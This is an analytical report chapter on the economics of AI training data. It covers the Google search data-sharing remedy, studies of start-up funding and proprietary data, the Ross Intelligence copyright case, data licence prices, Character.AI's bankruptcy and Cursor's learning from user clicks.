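### The court order to share Google's data

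In August 2024, US judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in search, mainly through contracts that made it the default search engine on phones and browsers. He counted the loss of data as part of the harm, because the contracts deprived rivals of searches they needed in order to improve. One analysis in the evidence found that, of 3.7 million different search phrases, 93% appeared only on Google and 4.8% only on Bing.

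In September 2025, Mehta ordered Google to share some of its search index and some of its data on how users interact with results, but not its advertising data, with qualifying competitors. He refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser and let it keep paying to be the default search engine. The court accepted that having a lot of data helps keep rivals out, and made sharing part of the remedy. But it didn't need to estimate how many users a rival would win with more data to decide whether Google had harmed competition. The evidence also showed that the amount of data a good search engine needs can fall. Google's RankEmbed, a model that helps rank results, trained on a hundredth of the data that earlier ranking models used and gave better results.

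Economists disagree about what forced data sharing would do. Klein and colleagues consider it necessary for competition but probably not sufficient, since Google also has its brand, its data centres and its default contracts. They cite a model by Prüfer and Schottmüller (2021) in which a small firm doesn't invest in a better product because the leader, with more data, could copy it cheaply. The leader then invests less too, because it faces no threat. In this model, sharing data would give both firms a reason to innovate.

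Hagiu and Wright (2021) warn that forced data sharing can hurt customers overall. In the entrant example, customers received $9 each in discounts because the entrant wanted their data. A firm that gets the data anyway has less reason to offer such discounts, and a leader that must share what it learns has less reason to compete for customers.

The history of search gives some support to both sides. In the 1990s, Google entered a market that Yahoo led, with an algorithm that ranked pages by the links between them and used no data on users' behaviour. But Google began to learn from clicks in 2001, and Klein and colleagues say this made it the market leader by 2003. Since then, better technology has done little to weaken its position. Microsoft built ChatGPT into Bing in February 2023, but by September 2024 global market shares had hardly changed.

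Both sides have appealed against Mehta's decisions. Google wants the appeals court to throw out the monopoly ruling, arguing that it simply competed well (MediaPost, *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict*, 2026). The government wants the court to uphold the ruling but stop Google from sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others (MediaPost, *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*, 2026). Critics such as Vaheesan also consider the remedies far too mild for the offence (*The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, 2026). Vaheesan works at the Open Markets Institute, which filed a brief supporting the government.

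The parties are still arguing in the trial court about how to carry out the order. Google says the measures proposed by the government and the states go beyond what Mehta intended, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*. Both sides asked the appeals court to hear the case as early as December 9, 2026, Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports, so a decision before 2027 is unlikely.

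## Surveys, funding records and cases of AI start-ups

Cliqz could not match Google on rare searches, but it had users whose clicks it could learn from. A new company has no users to supply data, and it needs data to build a product that would attract them. Start-ups with their own data raise more money than others, though investors may be rewarding something else about them. Some companies have failed with plenty of data, and others have succeeded after starting with almost none.

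### Getting the first examples

Suppose a start-up wants to sell software that reads invoices. After training on 1,000 invoices, the software has an excess error of 20%, but customers will accept only 5%. If the exponent of its learning curve is 0.35, it needs about 52 times as much data, or 52,000 invoices. If each customer handles 2,000 invoices a year, 26 customers would have to use the software for a year before its error fell to an acceptable level.

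Start-ups with too little data usually pay people to check every result until the software improves. Checking 52,000 invoices at 50 cents each costs $26,000, which almost any start-up can afford. Checking the same number of medical scans, at $50 of a specialist's time each, would cost $2.6 million, and the company would have to spend it before knowing whether anybody would buy the product.

*Understanding How Startups Use AI-as-a-Service* (Impink, Sako and Seamans, 2024) summarises several rounds of a survey of AI founders. 83% said they trained models on customers' data, and 37% agreed that training data mattered most to their success. Only 52% kept the right to reuse the data. In the 2024 round, start-ups that let customers adapt the product with their own data were somewhat less likely to hold reuse rights. Without those rights, the invoice company has 26 separate collections of 2,000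 invoices instead of one collection of 52,000, and its excess error for each customer stays at about 16%.

Large companies also ask for a lot before they share data. SignalFire, a venture capital firm, lists some of their requests in its guide *How startups can build AI data partnerships with corporates*. They want proof that nobody can later identify whose records the data contains, a promise that the start-up won't use the data to compete with them, and continued access to the product if the start-up fails. The promise not to compete is awkward, because a model trained on one bank's records is most useful to other banks.

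### Own data and later funding

The most detailed statistical evidence comes from *The Role of Data for AI Startup Growth* (Bessen, Impink and colleagues, 2021), later published in *Research Policy*. The team contacted executives at 2,517 AI start-ups and got 325 replies over 15 months. Of these, 159 answered the question about data and had funding records in Crunchbase, a database of companies and investments. The team then matched firms that held proprietary data with firms that didn't, by location, age and number of staff, which left 150 firms.

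In the survey, 56% of firms said their product relied on proprietary data and 79% used data from customers. The outcome variable was the logarithm of the money each firm raised between January 2019 and May 2020. The team controlled for each firm's earlier funding, its age and whether it had a San Francisco address, and corrected for some kinds of firm being less likely to reply.

| Firms with proprietary data, compared with firms without it | Firms in the analysis | Coefficient | Standard error |
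|---|---|---|---|
| All | 150 | 2.66 | 1.02 |
| Those that also use customers' data | 150 | 1.91 | 1.10 |
| Those that use no customers' data | 150 | 4.82 | 1.68 |
| Where founders say data is a major advantage | 61 | 4.53 | 1.93 |
| Where founders say it isn't | 59 | −0.34 | 1.46 |

The first coefficient, 2.66, is probably not due to chance, although the plausible range runs from about 0.7 to 4.7. Its size is much harder to interpret, because most of these firms apparently raised nothing in the period. Zero has no logarithm, so the measure gives those firms a score of 0. The coefficient therefore can't be read in the usual way, which would mean that firms with their own data raised e^2.66, or about 14, times as much money.

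A firm that raised $3.3 million has a score of 15. If that amount was typical of the firms that raised money, the average score of 4.33 implies that about 29% of all the firms raised any. A coefficient of 2.66 could then mean that holding data raised the chance of getting any money by 18 percentage points (2.66 divided by 15) and had no effect on the amounts. The coefficient also depends on the currency unit. In thousands of dollars, the same firm would score 8.1, the coefficient would be about 1.4, and the usual reading would change from "14 times as much" to "4 times as much". Chen and Roth (2024) showed that this problem affects any study that takes logarithms of a quantity with many zeros.

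In a second analysis, which does not use logarithms, Bessen and colleagues tested whether a firm's funding grew faster after the start of 2019 than before. Firms with proprietary data were 23 percentage points more likely to have faster growth, with a standard error of 6 points. That is a large difference, since only 22% of the survey's respondents had faster growth.

The split by founders' opinion fits the idea that data helps only in some markets, but it is based on very few firms. Where founders saw no major advantage, the plausible range runs from −3.2 to 2.5, so an effect nearly as large as the overall one remains possible. The finding that customers' data helps less is also uncertain, because only about 15% of respondents used their own data and no customers' data, which would be roughly two dozen of the 150.

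Bessen and colleagues admit that well-funded firms may find it easier to get proprietary data. A founder with good connections can get both a hospital's records and an investor's attention, and a founder on a second company may bring data from the first. Controlling for earlier funding removes only part of this bias. Funding also depends on investors' beliefs, so if they think that data protects a company, they will fund companies that have it, whether or not they are right.

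The sample has a bigger gap when it comes to showing when a data shortage stops a product. Most of the firms came from a list of start-ups that had already raised money and were still operating, so a start-up that never got enough data to launch had little chance of being on it.

### Paying for data with shares

Some start-ups give a client shares in exchange for its data. Impink and colleagues offer a theory of why, based on the economics of *incomplete contracts*, which can't cover everything that might happen.

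When a hospital supplies scans to a start-up, nobody can say in advance how much they will improve the model, and afterwards it is hard to separate their contribution from that of other data or the engineers' work. If the model makes a harmful mistake, the blame is just as hard to divide. Each side can also exploit the other. The hospital can demand better terms once the start-up has built its product around the scans, and the start-up can sell the trained model to the hospital's competitors. A stake in the start-up gives the hospital a share of any gain without anybody having to measure where it came from. It also saves the start-up cash, since a 2 per cent stake in a company worth $10 million gives the hospital $200,000 on paper without any cash payment.

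The theory's full solution is for one side to own both the data and the model, so Impink and colleagues suggest this may be one reason customers buy AI start-ups. Their survey does not support this so far, because start-ups' answers about reusing customers' data were not significantly related to their answers about being acquired. Nobody seems to have measured whether start-ups that trade shares for data end up with better products.

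### Venture investment after the GDPR

Privacy law offers a rough natural experiment. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect across the European Union in May 2018, requires companies to have a legal basis for using personal data and in many cases to delete it on request. If start-ups depend on such data, investors should have become less willing to invest in European ones after the law took effect.

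Jia, Jin and Wagman compared technology investment in the EU and the United States before and after the law. In the first version of their study, from 2018, they reported that the number of weekly deals in the EU fell by 17.6% relative to the United States, and the average amount raised per deal fell by 39.6%. If both figures held, total investment would have fallen by about half, which seems too large an effect for one law. American investment may have been growing faster in 2018 for other reasons, and investors may have held back only until they understood the rules.

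The study also covered technology companies in general. The GDPR imposes legal costs even on start-ups that have all the data they need, so a fall in investment doesn't show that the companies ran short of data. The study is fairly good evidence that data rules can discourage investors, at least for a while, but weaker evidence about how much data a product needs.

### Investors who disagree about data

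Many investors consider proprietary data the best *moat*, or lasting protection against competitors, that an AI start-up can have. In January 2025, TechCrunch reported on a survey of 20 venture investors who back companies selling to businesses. More than half said the quality or rarity of a start-up's data would give it an edge. They reason that anybody can rent the same general models, so only the data differs.

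Martin Casado and Peter Lauten of the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz had argued the opposite in *The Empty Promise of Data Moats* (2019). They said that most supposed network effects from data are only effects of scale, and that these weaken as a company grows. A chatbot for customer support quickly collects the common questions. After that, most new conversations repeat old ones, so each new kind of question costs more to find and is asked less often. Data also goes out of date. A rival can therefore get most of the benefit for much less than the leader spent.

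Their cost argument is right, and it describes the long-tail problem in financial terms. Whether it removes the data moat depends on how much error users can tolerate. A support chatbot can pass an unusual question to a person, so its owner loses little by lacking data on rare cases. A product that has to handle rare cases by itself needs those expensive examples, and a company that has already paid for them is hard to catch. Jang and Jang (2026), in *How Does AI Data Shape the Competitive Advantage of Artificial Intelligence Startups?*, similarly conclude from case studies that the strategic value of data depends on how specific the audience is.

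Everyone quoted here has money at stake. Investors in companies with unusual data gain when others believe that such data keeps competitors out, because the companies then sell for more. Andreessen Horowitz funds many software companies that start without data, and it gains if founders and buyers don't see that as a weakness. Neither side published its investment returns by how much data each company had, which would be far better evidence than opinions.

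### Ross Intelligence

Ross Intelligence is the clearest case of a start-up that shut down because of how it got its training data. Three computer science students from Toronto founded it to build a search engine that answers plain-language legal questions with passages from court opinions. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, gives the facts in its opinion in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (2026).

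Ross could use about ten million court opinions, free of copyright, but it lacked labelled examples showing which passages answer which questions. It hired a company called LegalEase to write about 25,000 memos. Each contained a legal question and four to six passages, which the writers marked as great, good, topical or irrelevant. That makes 100,000 to 150,000 labelled passages.

To save effort, the writers took many questions from Westlaw, the legal research service of Thomson Reuters. Westlaw's editors write *headnotes*, short statements of the points of law in each opinion, and link each one to the passage it comes from. A headnote supplied both a question and, usually, the passage to mark as "great". Ross was openly competing with Westlaw, and some law firms had switched. Thomson Reuters sued in 2020, and Ross closed early the next year, saying the case had left it unable to raise money.

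The trial court found that the memo questions were so close to 2,243 headnotes that no reasonable juror could deny the copying. In September 2026 the Third Circuit upheld its ruling that the headnotes are protected by copyright and that Ross's use of them was not *fair use*, the exception in American law that allows some copying without permission. Ross then asked all the court's judges to rehear the case, arguing that the panel had "asked the wrong question" at every turn, according to Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Copyright Case Heads to the Supreme Court* that the court refused on December 2 and that Ross's lawyers plan to ask the Supreme Court to hear the case. If the justices agree, it will be their first case on whether training AI on copyrighted material is fair use.

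The copied headnotes correspond to at most 9% of the memos. If a lawyer had needed two hours, at $40 an hour, to write each of those questions and find its passage from scratch, replacing all 2,243 would have cost about $180,000. More of the memos may have borrowed from Westlaw than the court counted, but even several times that sum is small for a company with investors. Ross could therefore probably have fixed its data shortage with money, but not the lawsuit.

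More recent general models can already process legal English, so they need far fewer labelled passages to learn to identify an answer, although a lawyer still has to check that the answer is right. In 2023, Thomson Reuters paid $650 million for Casetext, a start-up whose legal assistant ran on one such model, OpenAI's GPT-4.

### Licences and closed websites

A start-up that wants to avoid Ross's fate can buy a licence. Reuters reported typical prices in April 2024, mostly from people who sell data:

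| Material | Price |
|---|---|
| Text | $0.001 per word |
| One photograph | $1 to $2 |
| One short video | $2 to $4 |
| One hour of longer film | $100 to $300 |

At these prices, a small, specialised collection is affordable. A hundred million words would cost $100,000. The 363 billion tokens of financial text that Bloomberg took from its archive would cost about $270 million, assuming three words for every four tokens. Photographs can be cheaper to take than to license, since a usable ObjectNet picture cost about 48 cents in wages.

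Owners of the best-known collections sell access through private deals. Google reportedly agreed to pay about $60 million a year for Reddit's posts, and OpenAI over $250 million across five years for News Corp's articles. Few new companies can match that. Jia, Oala and colleagues (2026), in *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators*, examined 73 public data deals and found that the terms are often opaque. Most of the value goes to companies that gather other people's work, and the creators' documented royalties round to zero. Secrecy also hurts buyers, because a start-up can't tell whether a quoted price is fair. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (2025) compares training data, which still has few quality grades or reference prices, with older markets. Grain buyers and sellers argued over quality until the American government introduced grades, and oil trading was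 chaotic until it had reference prices.

Copying text from the open web costs less, but websites are restricting it. A site can use a file called robots.txt to list which *crawlers*, or programs that visit pages automatically, should stay away. Longpre and others (2024) checked 14,000 websites that supply common training collections. In one year, new restrictions covered about 5% of the text in C4, one of the most popular collections, and 28% of the text from its most important and best-maintained sources. Crawlers can ignore the file, but in July 2025 Cloudflare, which carries traffic for about a fifth of websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers.

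These restrictions favour companies that crawled the web early, because they still have their copies. They affect most start-ups less than might be expected, because old public archives of the web remain available and few start-ups now pre-train their own models. They most hurt start-ups that need fresh text on one subject from a few good sites.

### Character.AI's conversations

A large private store of data did not keep Character.AI from filing for bankruptcy in October 2026. Its users chat with artificial characters, often for hours and about intimate matters, which gave the company conversations that few others have. Investors valued it at $1 billion in 2023, in a round led by Andreessen Horowitz (Koebler, 2026, *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*). Its chief executive blamed the bankruptcy on legal, regulatory and operational problems (CBS News,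 *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*). Families had sued the company after their children died by suicide or harmed themselves.

Character.AI's finances were bad even without the lawsuits. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) gives figures that Koebler found in the chief executive's declaration to the court. Computing cost $13.8 million a month in 2024 and $10 million in 2025, while monthly revenue never rose above $5.3 million. To save money, the company stopped developing its own general models and instead did further training on models that anyone can download. By August 2026, it was still losing $8–9 million a month.

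Data from conversations can make a chatbot a better companion, and years of chat history give a user a reason to stay. But the data doesn't make each reply much cheaper to compute or make teenagers more willing to pay for a subscription. It may have added a lot to the product in terms of Hagiu and Wright's seven questions, but the product lost money.

The bankruptcy auction also gave a rough price for the data store, as a buyer called Smirks and Pangs bid over $32 million for the platform, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The company says this is not a sale to a data buyer, since user data moves with the platform so that people can keep using their accounts. The deal excludes data from users under 18, and the court will consider the sale on December 7 and 8.

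State attorneys general put the number of American accounts at more than 21 million, including 2.1 million that belong to minors (Dupré, 2026, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*). The bid comes to about $1.70 for each of the other accounts, and it also covers the brand, the apps and the models. The conversations might be worth more to a healthy company, because forced sales bring low prices and 42 attorneys general objected to this one. But even rare data is a poor asset if its owner can't freely sell or reuse it.

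### Learning from programmers' choices

Anysphere launched Cursor, a program for writing code, in 2023 with almost no data of its own. Cursor sent users' requests to models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Those models were good enough to attract programmers, whose work then produced training examples.

One of Cursor's features suggests the next edit, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025), the company describes how it trains the model behind this feature:

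1. The current model makes suggestions to users, who accept or ignore them.
2. Each accepted suggestion earns the model a reward and each rejected one a penalty. In the company's example these are 0.75 and −0.25, and making no suggestion earns 0.
3. Training adjusts the model to earn more, and the company sends the new version to users.
4. Within about two hours, it has enough responses for the next round.

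If a user accepts a suggestion with probability p, the expected reward is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), or p − 0.25. A model that maximises this reward will make a suggestion only when the chance of it being accepted is above 25%.

Anysphere received more than 400 million requests a day, which provided labels at no extra cost. The company reported that its new model made 21% fewer suggestions and that users accepted them 28% more often. Users therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01) and saw fewer unwanted ones. By November 2025, Anysphere had passed $1 billion in yearly revenue, and investors including Andreessen Horowitz valued it at $29.3 billion.

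This kind of training works best with responses to the latest version of the model, so an archive of last year's clicks would be of limited use to a rival. The protection comes from having millions of users today, and it is far from complete because OpenAI and Anthropic also sell coding tools and can learn from their own users. Cursor was popular before the company had much usage data, so we can't tell from its success how much the data contributed.

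The general models clearly removed the first obstacle, though. Impink and colleagues note that start-ups are more likely to adapt an existing language model than to pay to build one from scratch. Gupta, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI and Entrepreneurship*, found that after the release of ChatGPT, American venture capital moved towards smaller and more frequent investments, which increased the number of new firms. We would expect this if a first product had become cheaper to build. But they explain the shift mainly by AI doing work that junior staff used to do, so a smaller need for data can be only part of the explanation.

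Coding suits this approach unusually well because a bad suggestion wastes only a second of the user's time, and the user labels each suggestion with a keypress. A company that predicts which bridges will crack may wait years for its first label, and nobody would use a version that was wrong three times out of four.

### Selling robot recordings

Robot developers have no general model that works well enough to attract users in this way, so a market in recordings has developed. Scale AI, which supplies labelled data to AI companies, now also records robot data, and Dexory sells data from its warehouse robots. Figure paid about 94 cents per home video, counting those it later threw away.

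Teleoperated recordings cost far more than video. The earlier estimate comes to $45 per usable hour before rent, repairs or profit. Sellers have to charge at least that while competing with video, some of which is free. In November 2025 the start-up Build AI gave away 10,000 hours of first-person video from factories.

A collection centre also takes the technical risk that recordings from one kind of robot hand may be of little use for the next. A better method for learning from human video can also remove much of the demand for teleoperation. The robot training centres planned in China face both risks. Selling the data also limits how much it protects any company from competitors. If five robot companies can buy the same collection, it gives none of them an advantage over the other four. A seller can grant one company exclusive rights, but then has to recover the whole cost from that customer.

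### A bet on needing less data

Flapping Airplanes, a research company, raised $180 million in January 2026 to develop models that learn from much less data. That would cover 13 months of computing at Character.AI's 2024 rate of spending. In *Partnering With Flapping Airplanes*, Cahn explains why the venture firm Sequoia invested. Cahn thinks data, not computing power, now limits AI: "There is only one Internet, and we've run out of it." The founders look to biology for ideas, and the company expects to fund research that may take five to ten years.

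Cahn overstates the shortage, since much of the public text was probably still unused. But the case for the company doesn't depend on the web running out of text. If Byrnes is right that people have a better learning method, finding it would be very valuable in every field where examples are expensive. The risk is that much of people's advantage comes from experience, which no algorithm can replace. Established laboratories are also looking for ways to use less data, and known methods such as ensembles already reduce the amount needed somewhat.

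A new method that needed only a tenth of the examples would make some proprietary data less valuable and some more valuable. The invoice company could reach its target with 5,200 invoices from three customers instead of 52,000 from 26, but so could its rivals. A firm whose only advantage was a large collection of ordinary invoices would lose most of its protection from competitors. A hospital with 300 scans of a rare disease might have enough to build a product for the first time, while rivals with no scans still could not.
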